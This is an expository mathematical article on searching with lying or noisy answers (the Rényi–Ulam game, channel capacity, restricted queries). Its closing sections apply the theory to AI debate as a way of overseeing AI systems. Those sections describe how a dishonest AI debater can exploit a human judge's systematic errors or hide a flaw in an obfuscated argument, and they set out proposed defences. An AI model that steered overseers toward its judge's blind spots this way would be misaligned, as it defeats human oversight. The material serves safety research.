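Entropy also shows why no method can use fewer questions, to leading order. In a long game, about pn of the n answers are false, and there are roughly 2^(H(p)·n) ways to place that many errors. By the same counting as in the volume bound, M · 2^(H(p)·n) can be at most about 2^n. Each answer is one bit, of which H(p) is used to identify the errors and 1 − H(p) is left to identify the item. Coding theorists call 1 − H(p) the *capacity* of the channel. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives log₂ M/(1 − H(p)) as the expected number of questions that is necessary and sufficient, to leading order, for the probability of error to approach zero.

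In 1961, Rényi found the same leading term for the number of questions without adaptive questioning. He chose every question at random, in effect tossing a coin for each candidate to decide whether to include it. The correct item ends with a lie count near pn. Any other candidate's count is near n/2, because about half of the answers would be lies if it were the item. The chance that a particular wrong candidate has a count as low as pn is about 2^(−(1 − H(p))·n). There are M − 1 wrong candidates, so the expected number with counts this low falls below one once n passes log₂ M/(1 − H(p)).

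When errors are random, the timing of the questions therefore doesn't change the leading term in the number needed. Wu and Wagner (2021), in *A Practical Coding Scheme for the BSC with Feedback*, note that feedback leaves the capacity of this channel unchanged and barely improves the finer measures of performance. The limit for random errors is one half in both the batch game and the adaptive game, whereas the limit for chosen lies is one quarter, one third or one half, depending on the rules.

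### What a required confidence adds

A Questioner who fixes the number of questions in advance has to include extra ones in case there are more errors than expected. The number of errors typically differs from pn by something on the order of √n, so the bound in *Noisy searching* has an extra term proportional to √(log M · log(1/δ)). A Questioner who may stop as soon as one candidate is likely enough asks extra questions only when the extra errors occur.

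For that kind of search, Gu and Xu quote a bound that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974. If every candidate is equally likely at the start, the expected number of comparisons is at most

(log₂ M + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)).

The table compares this bound with the cost of repeating every question, for a million candidates and a risk of 1 per cent.

| Error rate p | Leading cost | Keeping probabilities | Repeating each question |
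|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 | 56 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 103 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 168 | 234 | 450 |
| 0.4 | 686 | 935 | 1,900 |

The 1974 paper was in Russian, and in 2008 Ben-Or and Hassidim, probably unaware of it, published a similar result. *Noisy searching* identifies two flaws in their proof and supplies a corrected one. The more serious flaw concerns independence. Each answer is wrong independently of the others, but the choice of later questions depends on earlier answers, so if one picks out the questions that fell in a certain range, their answers don't behave like independent coin tosses.

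Gu and Xu found the exact price of confidence for comparisons, to leading order:

(1 − δ) · log₂ M/(1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The second term is the number of questions needed to check the result by repetition. It has a factor of 2 because the Questioner must confirm that the item is neither below nor above its supposed place. Making the risk a thousand times smaller adds about 8 questions at p = 0.1, 41 at p = 0.3 and 170 at p = 0.4, whatever the size of the set. A Questioner who can ask any question can check the result with "Is it this one?", which takes about half as many questions.

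The factor 1 − δ in the first term comes from a trick of little practical use. A Questioner who may fail with probability δ can guess at random, without asking any questions, in just under a fraction δ of games. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses this to lower the expected number of questions. Its main result concerns searches in which the probability of a "yes" is slightly lower on one side of the target than on the other, and the two probabilities need not be centred on one half. The number of questions needed is again log₂ M divided by a capacity, here the capacity of a channel that flips 0s and 1s at different rates.

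### Berlekamp's curve for chosen lies

The *rate* of a strategy is log₂ M divided by the number of questions, or the number of bits that each question contributes to identifying the item. Wu and Wagner set the best possible rates for large sets side by side, assuming adaptive questions in both cases:

- Random errors: 1 − H(p), for any p below one half.
- Chosen lies: 1 − H(f), for f up to (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191. From there to one third, the rate is (1 − 3f) · log₂((1 + √5)/2), which is about 0.694 · (1 − 3f).

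Deppe, Maringer and Lebedev (2020), in *How to apply the rubber method for channels with feedback*, give the same formula and say who proved which part. Berlekamp showed that no strategy can beat the curve and that the straight part is achievable. Zigangirov later did the same for the curved part. (Wu and Wagner print the straight part as continuing to f = 1, which must be a slip, since the formula is negative above one third.)

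When the fraction of wrong answers is below 0.191, searching with chosen lies takes no more questions than searching with random errors, to leading order. Above 0.191, the number of extra questions is small at first and then grows without limit.

| Error rate or lie fraction | Extra questions for chosen lies |
|---|---|
| up to 0.191 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 9% |
| 0.30 | 71% |
| 0.32 | 244% |
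| 1/3 to 1/2 | no number is enough |

These percentages apply to very large sets. For a million candidates and f = 0.20, the exact minimum against chosen lies is 65 questions, fewer than the leading-order estimate of 72 for random errors. This is because the Responder may lie at most 13 times in 65 answers, whereas random errors at a rate of 0.2 exceed 13 in over 40 per cent of games.

### Where the straight line comes from

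The whole curve follows from two bounds from the game with a fixed number of lies. The volume bound caps the rate at 1 − H(f), and under the translation bound, removing one lie saves at least three questions.

Suppose the Questioner can win with n questions and fn lies. Take away lies, and three questions with each, until the lie fraction has fallen to some lower value g. The number of questions minus three times the number of lies stays the same throughout, so the shorter game has n(1 − 3f)/(1 − 3g) questions. The Questioner can win that game too, so the volume bound applies to it:

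log₂ M ≤ n · (1 − 3f) · (1 − H(g))/(1 − 3g).

This holds for every g up to f, and the strictest limit comes from the g that makes the last fraction smallest. If f is at least about 0.191, that is g ≈ 0.191, where the fraction equals log₂((1 + √5)/2). If f is smaller, it is g = f, which gives the volume bound.

The switch can also be put in terms of the price of a lie. For a set of fixed size, the volume bound implies that one more lie costs

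log₂((1 − f)/f) / (1 + log₂(1 − f))

further questions. This is more than three when f is low, exactly three at f = (3 − √5)/4, and less than three above that. But the Responder can always make a lie cost three questions, so from that point on the volume bound is too optimistic.

The golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, comes from a strategy that achieves the line. The earlier code with deletions reserved two zeros in a row as a delete signal, but it carried only half a bit of message per symbol. The *rubber method*, which Ahlswede, Deppe and Lebedev introduced in 2005, uses every string that has no two zeros in a row. Such a string is either 1 followed by a string of the same kind that is one symbol shorter, or 01 followed by one that is two symbols shorter. The number of strings of each length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the previous two lengths, which gives the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3,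 5, 8, 13 and so on. These grow by a factor close to the golden ratio at each step, so each symbol carries about 0.694 bits. A lie still uses up three transmissions. For large sets, the minimum number of questions at lie fractions above 0.191 is therefore about 1.44 · log₂ M/(1 − 3f).

With three zeros as the delete signal, each lie uses four transmissions, but fewer strings are forbidden, so each symbol carries 0.879 bits. This version is optimal at a lie fraction of about 0.080. Deppe and colleagues explain that each signal length gives a straight line that touches the curve 1 − H(f) at one point.

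No one knows the corresponding curve for the batch game. According to *Adversarial Channels with O(1)-Bit Partial Feedback* (2023), feedback raises the best rate against chosen lies at every lie fraction between zero and one third, but never against random errors.

### Taking away the Responder's advantages

A Responder who chooses when to lie has several advantages over random errors. The Responder sees each question before answering it, can bunch the lies together, and can use them to keep one particular wrong item from being ruled out. The Questioner also has to win with certainty, whereas a high probability of winning is enough against random errors. Games that remove some of these advantages show which ones matter.

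*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2015) studies a Responder who may lie only when an independent coin flip allows it. The Responder sees the question, remembers the whole game, and may tell the truth even when a lie is allowed. The Questioner searches a network and needs, to leading order, the same number of questions as with random errors, log₂ M/(1 − H), where H is the entropy of the coin.

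When a yes-or-no question splits the weight evenly, either answer halves the total, so the Responder can influence only the correct item's weight. Lying whenever the coin permits lowers that weight the most, and it produces ordinary random errors. With such questions, a Responder who can lie only when the coin allows it therefore gains nothing from knowing the question or favouring a particular wrong item.

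The opposite case is a Responder who chooses when to lie but can't see the questions. This Responder fixes the positions of fn lies before the game and can bunch them in any way. The Questioner can prepare a batch of questions suited to random errors and shuffle them in a way the Responder can't predict, so that the lies fall on a random selection of questions. *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* (2014) gives the best rate for the equivalent coding problem, where the literature calls this adversary "oblivious". That rate is again 1 − H(f), so the limit is one half.

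| | Responder chooses when to lie | A coin decides when lying is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Responder sees the question | limit of 1/3 | limit of 1/2 |
| Responder does not see it | limit of 1/2 | limit of 1/2 |

(The table assumes an adaptive Questioner who may make random choices and only has to succeed with high probability.)

The gap appears only when the Responder has both powers. Research on codes without feedback shows how up to date the Responder's view must be. *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries* (2012) describes a range of delays, from an adversary who sees each bit as it is sent to an oblivious one, who sees none of them. *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels* (2009) proves that the rate against an adversary with no delay is at most 1 − 4f, and zero when f is one quarter or more, even if the sender makes random choices. But *A characterization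 of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels* reports that the rate goes back up to 1 − H(f) if the adversary's view lags by any fixed fraction of the message, however small.

Dropping the demand for certainty does not help the Questioner against a Responder with both powers. In the game with three counters, the Responder reacts to each question as it comes, so random questions are no harder to deal with. Suppose the Responder picks one of the three candidates at random as the item and follows that strategy for as long as the item's lie count allows. Two of the three candidates survive, so the item is one of them with probability two thirds. The Questioner can't tell which and names the wrong one at least half of the time. When a third of the answers may be lies, the Questioner therefore fails in at least one game in three, however long the game is. When the share of lies is below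 one third, random choices do reduce the feedback needed. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* credits Haeupler and colleagues with showing that, for a sender and receiver who use randomness, feedback on any fixed share of the bits is enough to correct a share of errors close to one third.

Requiring the Questioner to win every time does matter when the Responder can't see the questions. Each outcome of the Questioner's random choices is a strategy with no randomness, and the Responder can work through it in advance to find an item and a set of lie positions that defeat it. The Questioner would need every one of these strategies to win, so randomizing gains nothing and the limit falls back to one third.

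The Responder uses the two powers to protect a rival candidate, so the whole gap disappears if the Questioner may name a short list instead of a single answer. Joshi and colleagues note that allowing a list does not change the capacity when errors are random. Random errors do not favour any one wrong candidate, and the search spends little of its length separating the last two.

The timing of the lies also matters. Under a running limit, the Questioner can win at any fraction below one half. Without one, this threshold falls to one third, only because the Responder can lie more often than the fraction f early on and less often later.

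### Using one kind of strategy against the other kind of error

A strategy that works against a lie fraction f also works against random errors at any rate p below f. The strategy succeeds wherever the false answers fall, as long as at most fn of the n answers are false. By the law of large numbers, the share of random errors settles near p as the game gets longer, so the chance that it exceeds f shrinks towards zero. Wu and Wagner use this argument to show that their version of the rubber method also handles random errors. With a million candidates, 260 questions are enough to find the right one despite 78 chosen lies, a lie fraction of 0.3. Random errors at a rate of 0.2 would average 52 in a game of that length and exceed 78 about once in 20,000 games.

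At error rates below 0.191, a Questioner who doesn't know whether the errors are random or chosen can prepare for chosen lies by setting f slightly above the expected error rate. For large sets, this hardly changes the leading term in the number of questions. At error rates of one third or more, this is impossible, because no strategy can guarantee the right answer against that many chosen lies. But Pelc points out that strategies for the running limit lead to a search that handles random errors at any rate below one half, with a number of comparisons proportional to log M.

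The converse fails because a strategy for random errors only has to handle the patterns that chance is likely to produce. At p = 0.1, a Questioner who repeats each question until one answer leads by four can find one item in a million with less than a 1 per cent risk of error. A Responder who chooses the lies can defeat this strategy by lying the first four times the Questioner asks about one digit and answering every other question truthfully. The Questioner then settles all 20 digits in 80 questions and gets one wrong, although only 5 per cent of the answers were lies. Random errors at twice that rate would almost never do this, since the chance that the first four answers about a given digit are all wrong is one in 10,000.

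## Restricted questions and errors that repeat

Most of the strategies so far let the Questioner ask about any set of candidates and repeat questions. Many real tests allow neither. Some restrictions barely matter, while others make a large search impossible even with very few lies.

### One binary digit at a time

Each of a million candidates can be written as a 20-digit binary number. Suppose the Questioner may only ask whether a particular digit is 1, and the Responder answers "no" every time. However the Questioner spreads the questions, at least one digit comes up in no more than 5 per cent of them. If the number has a 1 in that place and 0s everywhere else, only the answers about that digit are false. A Responder who may lie in 5 per cent of the answers could have lied each time, so the Questioner can't tell this number from zero.

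This argument holds for games of any length, even if the questioning is adaptive. Numbers in a larger set have more digits, so the digit asked about least gets a smaller share of the questions. With M candidates, the Responder wins at any lie fraction of 1/log₂ M or more (log₂ M rounded up), and this limit falls towards zero as M grows. Dhagat and colleagues concluded that no single positive lie fraction is tolerable for sets of every size. At a lie fraction below 5 per cent, the Questioner can find one number in a million with 20 questions, but only because a game that short allows no lies.

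They also worked out exactly how many questions the Questioner needs when the Responder can lie at most e times in the whole game. The Questioner asks about each digit until one answer has come up e + 1 times, which settles that digit. Each of the 20 digits takes at most e + 1 true answers, and at most e answers are false overall, so 21e + 20 questions are enough. No strategy needs fewer, because the Responder can keep answering "no" until only one digit is unsettled and then use its lies there. If all the questions must be asked in one batch, the Questioner has to ask about every digit 2e + 1 times.

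Digit questions are weak because the answer about one digit can't be used to check the answer about another. If the Responder lies about the first digit and tells the truth about the other 19, the answers are consistent with each other and give a number that is wrong only in its first digit.

The questions used earlier for the batch game, about whether a group of digits contains an odd number of 1s, don't have this weakness because each digit affects many of the answers.

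Under a running limit, digit questions work at any lie fraction below one half, but the majority method described earlier needs very many of them. Dhagat and colleagues shorten the game by repeating each question only until the lie counts rule out half of the remaining candidates. At f = 0.4, the number of questions then grows at most in proportion to about M^0.74 instead of M^2.3.

### Comparisons

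Comparisons are less restrictive than they look because their answers overlap. Suppose the number is 700,000 and the Responder says that it is less than 500,000. If the later answers are true, the Responder will say that the number is not less than 250,000, not less than 375,000, not less than 437,500, and so on toward 500,000. Each of these answers counts against more of the numbers below 500,000, and none counts against 700,000. The later questions therefore test the first answer, even though the Questioner asks them to narrow the search.

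Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, found that comparisons take at most

log₂ M + e · log₂ log₂ M + O(e log e)

questions when e answers may be lies. The last term stands for an amount no larger than a constant multiple of e log e. The first two terms are the same as for unrestricted questions.

Their method replaces the candidates with points on a line, so that the volume of a state becomes a weighted length. As the number in the comparison moves along the line, the volume that a "yes" would leave changes smoothly. Some comparison must therefore split the volume exactly in half, so odd numbers no longer prevent an even split. At the end, the remaining points may lie in up to e + 1 separate pieces, and e more comparisons reduce these to one. Searching by comparisons therefore takes at most e questions more than the volume bound.

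| Lies | Any question | Comparisons | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 41 |
| 2 | 29 | 29 to 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 to 36 | 83 |
| 100 | 326 | 326 to about 380 | 2,120 |

The table covers searches among a million candidates with adaptive questions. For one lie, Rivest and colleagues' bound narrows the number of comparisons needed to 25 or 26, and Pelc credits Martin Aigner and David Innes with independently proving that 25 are enough.

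The same bound shows why the threshold is still one third. When there are many lies, the volume bound requires a little more than two questions per lie. Adding one comparison per lie brings this to a little more than three, so the Questioner can find the number as long as lies make up less than a third of the answers. Long (1992) proved in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* that the total is at most a constant multiple of log M + e, however large e is. At f = 0.2, finding one number in a million takes a little over 100 comparisons, versus 65 unrestricted questions.

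Plain comparisons are not always enough to match the volume bound exactly, even with one lie. Cicalese and Rossi (2017), in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, studied slightly richer questions of the form "Is the number in one of these k intervals?" For large sets whose size is a power of two, one interval is enough to match the bound with one lie, two with two lies, and four with three. With a million candidates, writing down the end points of four intervals takes about 160 bits, compared with a million bits for an arbitrary question.

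### How contradictions expose a lie

Dhagat and colleagues reached the one-third threshold by a different route, which shows the mutual protection step by step. They began with *prefix questions*, such as "Do the first four digits read 0110?" Each question picks out a block of consecutive numbers, and each half of a block is also a block. The Questioner keeps a chain of trusted "yes" answers, each placing the number in one half of the previous block.

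1. Ask whether the number is in the left half of the current block. If the answer is "yes", move into that half.
2. If the answer is "no", ask about the right half. If that answer is "yes", move there.
3. If both answers are "no", they contradict the "yes" that led to the current block. At least one of the three is a lie, so discard all three and return to the previous block.
4. When the block contains a single number, keep asking about that number. Each "no" cancels one earlier "yes".

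Each contradiction makes the Questioner discard at most three answers, at least one of which is a lie. With at most fn lies, the Questioner discards at most 3fn answers, so at least (1 − 3f)n remain. Each step down the chain takes at most two of these, so about (2 log₂ M + 1)/(1 − 3f) questions are enough. The feedback code with deletions, which also loses two true answers for each lie, needs almost the same number.

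Their description doesn't mention that the Questioner must, after going back, reuse any "no" it already has about the left half. If it asks again, the Responder can keep the search looping by lying in one of every four answers.

With comparisons, it takes two answers to support each block, one for each end. A contradiction can then involve four answers, and the simple version of the method works only for lie fractions below one quarter. To raise this limit back to one third, the Questioner confirms each block several times before halving it, so that most contradictions involve only three answers. The confirmations add many questions. At f = 0.2, the bound for this method with a million candidates is 1,000 comparisons, about ten times what Rivest and colleagues' method needs. Pelc reports that later researchers improved the constant, and that it comes close to 1 for small lie fractions.

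The Questioner can use some comparisons to check the answers to others only if it can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers. Exactly one comparison separates two neighbouring numbers, such as 499,999 and 500,000. In a batch, the Questioner can't know which neighbours it will need to tell apart, so it has to ask every comparison 2e + 1 times to tolerate e lies. With one lie and a million candidates, that takes almost three million questions, while a batch of digit questions takes 60. An adaptive Questioner repeats only the few comparisons close to the secret number.

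### Small sets

A laboratory that pools samples can usually mix only a few at a time. Fraknói, Márton and colleagues (2021), in *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries*, describe a search for one infected person in which each test covers at most k people and at most e tests give the wrong result. If the group is large enough compared with k, the minimum number of tests is about

(e + 1)M/k + log₂ k.

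For 1,000 people and pools of ten, the exact minimum is 103 tests without errors and 203 with one possible error. With no limit on pool size, the minimums would be 10 and 14.

The Responder again does well by answering "no". A negative test is evidence only that the people in that pool are not infected, and each of them stays under suspicion until e + 1 of their tests have come back negative. The Questioner therefore has to put almost everyone in at least e + 1 pools. If lies are limited to a fraction of the answers, a Responder who always says "no" wins once that fraction reaches k/(M − 1), which is about 1 per cent in this example. When the questions are about single digits or small pools, the Responder can win by lying only about whatever the Questioner has asked about least.

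### Lies in one direction

Half-lies, where only a "no" can be false, arise in optical communication. Pelc's example is a receiver that may miss a photon that arrived but won't detect one that nobody sent.

Rivest and colleagues proved that searching by comparisons with up to e half-lies is equivalent to a problem that involves no liar. The task is to find the leftmost point at which any of e + 1 rising curves crosses zero. The searcher asks whether a chosen curve is above zero at a chosen point. If the answer is "yes", the leftmost crossing must be to the left of that point. A "no" can mislead, because another curve may already have crossed zero.

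Allowing only one kind of answer to be false saves few questions when the number of lies is fixed and the set is large. Rivest and colleagues' formula also holds for these half-lies, with the same two leading terms. In a typical game, about half of the answers can be false, so e lies have only about 1/2^e as many possible arrangements. The Questioner can therefore search a set about 2^e times as large with the same number of questions, or search the same set with about one fewer question per lie. With one half-lie and 2^20 candidates, the minimum is 23 or 24 questions instead of 25.

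Limiting lies to "no" answers saves many more questions when the questions are weak. To find the largest of M numbers by comparing two at a time, the Questioner needs (e + 1)M − 1 comparisons if any answer may be a lie, but at most 2M + 2e − 4 if only a "no" may be. For 100 numbers and ten lies, that is 1,099 against 216. A "yes" is always true in the second case, so one "yes" settles a pair and the Questioner doesn't have to allow for ten lies about every pair.

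### When asking again gets the same answer

Repetition helps only if a false answer can be followed by a true one. Pelc studied a game in which it can't, because the errors come from permanent faults in the equipment that carries out the tests. A faulty unit gives the same wrong result each time, so the rules forbid the Questioner to repeat a question or to ask its opposite. (Asking "Is it C or D?" after "Is it A or B?" would add nothing with only four candidates.) He proved that the Questioner can find the item despite e lies exactly when

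e < 2^(M−3).

The formula comes from counting the questions that separate two candidates. If a question and its opposite count as one, there are 2^(M−1) ways to divide the candidates into two groups, including the one that leaves a group empty. Half of these, 2^(M−2), put a given pair on opposite sides. As in any error-correcting code, the Questioner needs at least 2e + 1 answers that separate each pair, so 2^(M−2) must be greater than 2e. If it is, asking every question once is enough.

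With three candidates, the Questioner cannot cope with even one permanent error. With four it can cope with one, with five three, and with 20 it can cope with 131,071. Large sets allow so many different questions that banning repeats makes little difference, at least with one lie. For any set of four or more, the adaptive game takes the same number of questions with or without repeats. But the batch game for four candidates needs six questions without repeats, while the earlier solution used five, two of which were repeats.

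Instead of repeating a question, the Questioner asks a different one that depends on the same fact. To check whether the item is A or B, the Questioner can ask "Is it A?", "Is it B?", "Is it A or C?" and "Is it A or D?" A fault in one of these tests doesn't affect the other three.

If the questions are restricted, there may be no substitutes. The same counting shows how much that matters for a million candidates:

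- Single digits: two numbers may differ in only one digit, so one permanent error is enough to defeat the Questioner.
- Comparisons: only one comparison separates two neighbours, so one permanent error is again enough. But numbers further apart have more comparisons between them, and e errors leave at most 2e + 1 consecutive numbers possible.
- Odd-or-even questions about groups of digits: 2^19 different questions separate any two numbers, so the Questioner can survive 262,143 permanent errors.

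Comparisons become useful again if the Questioner can recognise the item on finding it. Disser and Kratsch (2017), in *Robust and adaptive search*, considered someone looking for a file in a sorted register who may misread some of the keys. Each look at a position shows that the file is further on, further back or right there, and "right there" is never false. They compared one-off errors with errors that recur at the same positions. For both, they found methods that need at most

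(1 + 1/c) · log₂ M + (2c + 2)e

looks, where c is any number of at least 1. With a million files, ten errors and c = 1, that is about 80. The reliable match does the work that repetition does elsewhere, because it separates the file from its neighbours when the comparisons can't.

### Recurring random errors

Random errors may also repeat. Each question then has a fixed chance p of getting a wrong answer, and asking it again gives the same answer. If the Questioner can ask about any set and errors on different questions are independent, this repetition makes almost no difference, because Rényi's method of choosing every question at random practically never picks the same set twice. The method still needs about log₂ M/(1 − H(p)) questions.

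Recurring errors in comparisons rule out an exact answer. Suppose someone wants to insert a new item into a sorted list. Only a direct comparison with a particular entry shows whether the item belongs just before or just after it, and if that comparison is wrong, no other can correct it. The algorithm in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) doesn't repeat a comparison. It compares the new item with the original entry's neighbours instead, because they are almost always on the same side of the new item as that entry.

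Proxies can locate the item only approximately. Two positions 27 places apart have 27 different comparisons between them, and at p = 0.1 the chance that at least half are wrong is at most about one in a million. Positions only two or three places apart remain easy to confuse. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) gives a search for lists that are themselves slightly out of order. If every entry is within d places of where it belongs, and d is at least log n for a list of n entries, the search finds a position within a constant multiple of d of the right one. It takes time proportional to log n, like ordinary binary search.

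All these substitutes depend on the answers to different questions going wrong separately. Rényi's answerer, who "does not know certain facts", might get every question that depends on such a fact wrong, and so might a debate judge. In his example of the faulty machine, suppose that component 7 is broken but a bad connection makes it look sound in every test. Every group of components then passes, whether or not it includes component 7. The results would be the same if component 8 were broken and hidden in the same way. The bad connection makes half of all the possible tests give the wrong result, and no choice of groups can make up for that, so the engineer needs a test that doesn't use the connection.

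## Debate judges whose errors debaters can choose

In a debate, one of the two AI systems may argue for the wrong conclusion, and it helps choose the questions that the judge answers, whereas a faulty machine does not choose which components the engineer tests. The game corresponds to a debate roughly as follows.

| In the game | In a debate |
|---|---|
| The unknown item | The correct answer to the main question |
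| An answer | The judge's ruling on a small question |
| A lie | A wrong ruling |
| The Questioner chooses every question | The two debaters choose the questions between them |
| The Responder chooses which answers are false | The judge's weaknesses determine which rulings would be wrong |
| Both players know the limit on lies | At best, someone has measured how often the judge errs |

Lies do more damage than random errors only if the Responder both sees the questions and decides when to lie. When a debater decides which of an honest judge's mistakes come up, those mistakes have much the same effect as such lies, even though the judge does not decide when to be wrong.

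### Ten bad questions in a thousand

Suppose a claim is true only if 1,000 smaller claims are all true. One debater, Alice, defends it, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob picks a tenth of the argument to dispute, then a tenth of that, then a single small claim, and the judge rules on that claim alone. The judge would rule correctly on 990 of the small claims but wrongly reject the other ten.

If the main claim is true and Bob picks at random, he wins 1 per cent of the time. If he knows one of the ten bad questions, he can reach it in three steps and win every time. If all ten concern the same topic and fall in the same group of 100, and Bob knows only which group it is, he wins 10 per cent of the time.

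Alice can use the judge's errors too, because she decides how to break the claim down. Suppose the main claim is false and the judge would wrongly accept certain small claims. Alice can arrange her argument so that its only false step is one of these. An honest Bob finds the false step and steers the debate to it, but he loses because the judge accepts it.

Holding the debate again does not help if the debaters can return to the same question and the judge repeats the error.

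A debate that ends in one ruling has no redundancy, because the judge answers only once. In the game, telling two candidates apart takes three answers if one answer may be a lie. Bob's earlier choices narrow the argument, but they are not rulings, so they cannot be used to detect a wrong ruling at the end.

### Why one third does not carry over

The threshold of one third applies to a game with an honest Questioner who may ask about any set of candidates. In a debate, a dishonest debater chooses some of the questions, and the judge can answer only small ones. A yes-or-no debate has just two candidates, and the game's limit for two candidates is one half, but reaching that limit depends on repeating the question "Is it A?" A debate is needed because the judge cannot reliably answer that question.

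The game's limit on lies also applies to the answers actually given, whereas a test of a judge measures errors over a pool of possible questions. In the example, the judge is wrong on 1 per cent of the pool. If Bob steers the debate to one of those questions, the judge's only ruling is wrong, so the lie fraction in that debate is 100 per cent. A low error rate on the pool therefore does not show that the lie fraction is below one third, or any other limit, in actual debates.

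### An allowance for the judge's errors

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who first proposed AI debate, suggested a way to handle such errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute's outline of a safety argument based on debate had listed systematic human error as a weak point, and so had the research agenda of the AI company Anthropic.

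Irving starts from a long procedure that consults people at many points and would reach a safe answer if run in full, which is impractical. A debate is a shortcut through this procedure. Asking people enough questions can overcome their random errors, but overcoming systematic errors requires different questions. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

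The new rule lets Bob, who is trying to refute the claim, mark up to a fraction ε of the questions in advance. Whenever a marked question comes up, he may replace the judge's ruling with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any fraction ε of the rulings.

This protects against false claims, because an honest Bob can mark the questions that the judge gets wrong and correct the rulings. The cost falls on true claims that depend on every detail. With 1,000 equally likely questions and ε at 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite ten rulings. An argument that needs all 1,000 small claims fails after the first. If the conclusion needs only a majority, Alice is safe with 511 true claims, since 501 remain after Bob has overwritten ten. (She needs 521 if the judge would also wrongly reject ten others.)

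The guarantee is less clear for real AI systems because they have limited computing power. Bob could mark only sets of questions that he can describe compactly, and the judge's errors might not form such a set. Irving expected some version of the result to still hold but was not confident.

### Which questions count

The fraction ε means nothing until someone specifies which questions are counted. Irving considers two possibilities, the questions that people normally receive and the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. The error rates on these can be very different. Suppose people normally receive a million different questions, equally often, and get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. If the debaters learn to use only 1,000 questions, all among those 10,000, every ruling in their debates is wrong.

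Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters use, but they may not know which questions people normally ask. Measuring the judge's error rate on the debaters' questions is also closer to the game, where the limit on lies applies to the answers given. However, debaters may switch to other questions with further training, so the measurement could become outdated. Whichever questions researchers use, they are still assuming that the judge's error rate is below ε.

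A list of all the marked questions would also be far too long to write down, so Irving lets a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, stand in for it.

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The protocol saves a copy of Bob in his current state. This copy is Cliff.
3. To find out whether Bob has marked a question, the protocol puts it to Cliff, who then returns to the saved state. Cliff's decision about one question therefore cannot depend on which others came up before it.
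4. The protocol tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he marks no more than a fraction ε.
5. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob may set the ruling on any question that Cliff marks.

The test in step 4 works only if the researchers know which questions to sample from. Before the debate, Cliff must also work out which rulings Bob will want to change, and that could be very hard. Irving suggested building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds but did not know how, since different branches of an argument can lead to the same question.

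In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε or check it by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that for some questions, a team of experts with more time can give better answers, and comparing the judge's answers with theirs gives some idea of ε. He also suggested raising ε until the debates stop being useful for the task, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it a little. He admitted that the second method "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the debates are still useful, which may be smaller than the judge's error rate.

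Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive the overwriting. His analogy replaces the judge with an imaginary device that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer and stay within his allowance. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the device.

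The same thing happens with the million questions above, where an ε of 1 per cent lets Bob overwrite 10,000 rulings. If the main question depends on only 1,000 of them, he can change them all, and Alice loses even if every small claim is true. Dai's objection assumes that Bob marks the questions after seeing the main one, as he does in the version with Cliff. In such cases the rule still rejects false claims, but it also rejects nearly all true ones.

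### Betting on the smaller claims

Other researchers have left the judge's errors out of their models and designed protocols that do not accept arguments in which everything depends on one small claim. They originally aimed to deal with *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. Alice claims a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows she is wrong. But she splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To win an ordinary debate, Bob has to pick a range that contains one, and no one knows how to find such a range in a reasonable time.

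In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob does not have to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for these.
3. Alice picks a smaller claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the last two steps on the claim she picked. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction.
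5. After the last round, the judge rules on a single claim, and the payoff depends on how far Bob's probability was from the ruling.

In the prime number example with ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Bob's probability for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so obfuscation helps her very little.

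Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument if it needs every one of its parts. An honest Alice therefore has to break her claim down in a *stable* way. A breakdown has stability ρ if the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most ρ times the largest chance of error in any of the smaller claims. With ρ = 4, a 1 per cent chance of error in each smaller claim causes at most a 4 per cent chance of error in the main one, even if the errors tend to occur together. (An early preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.)

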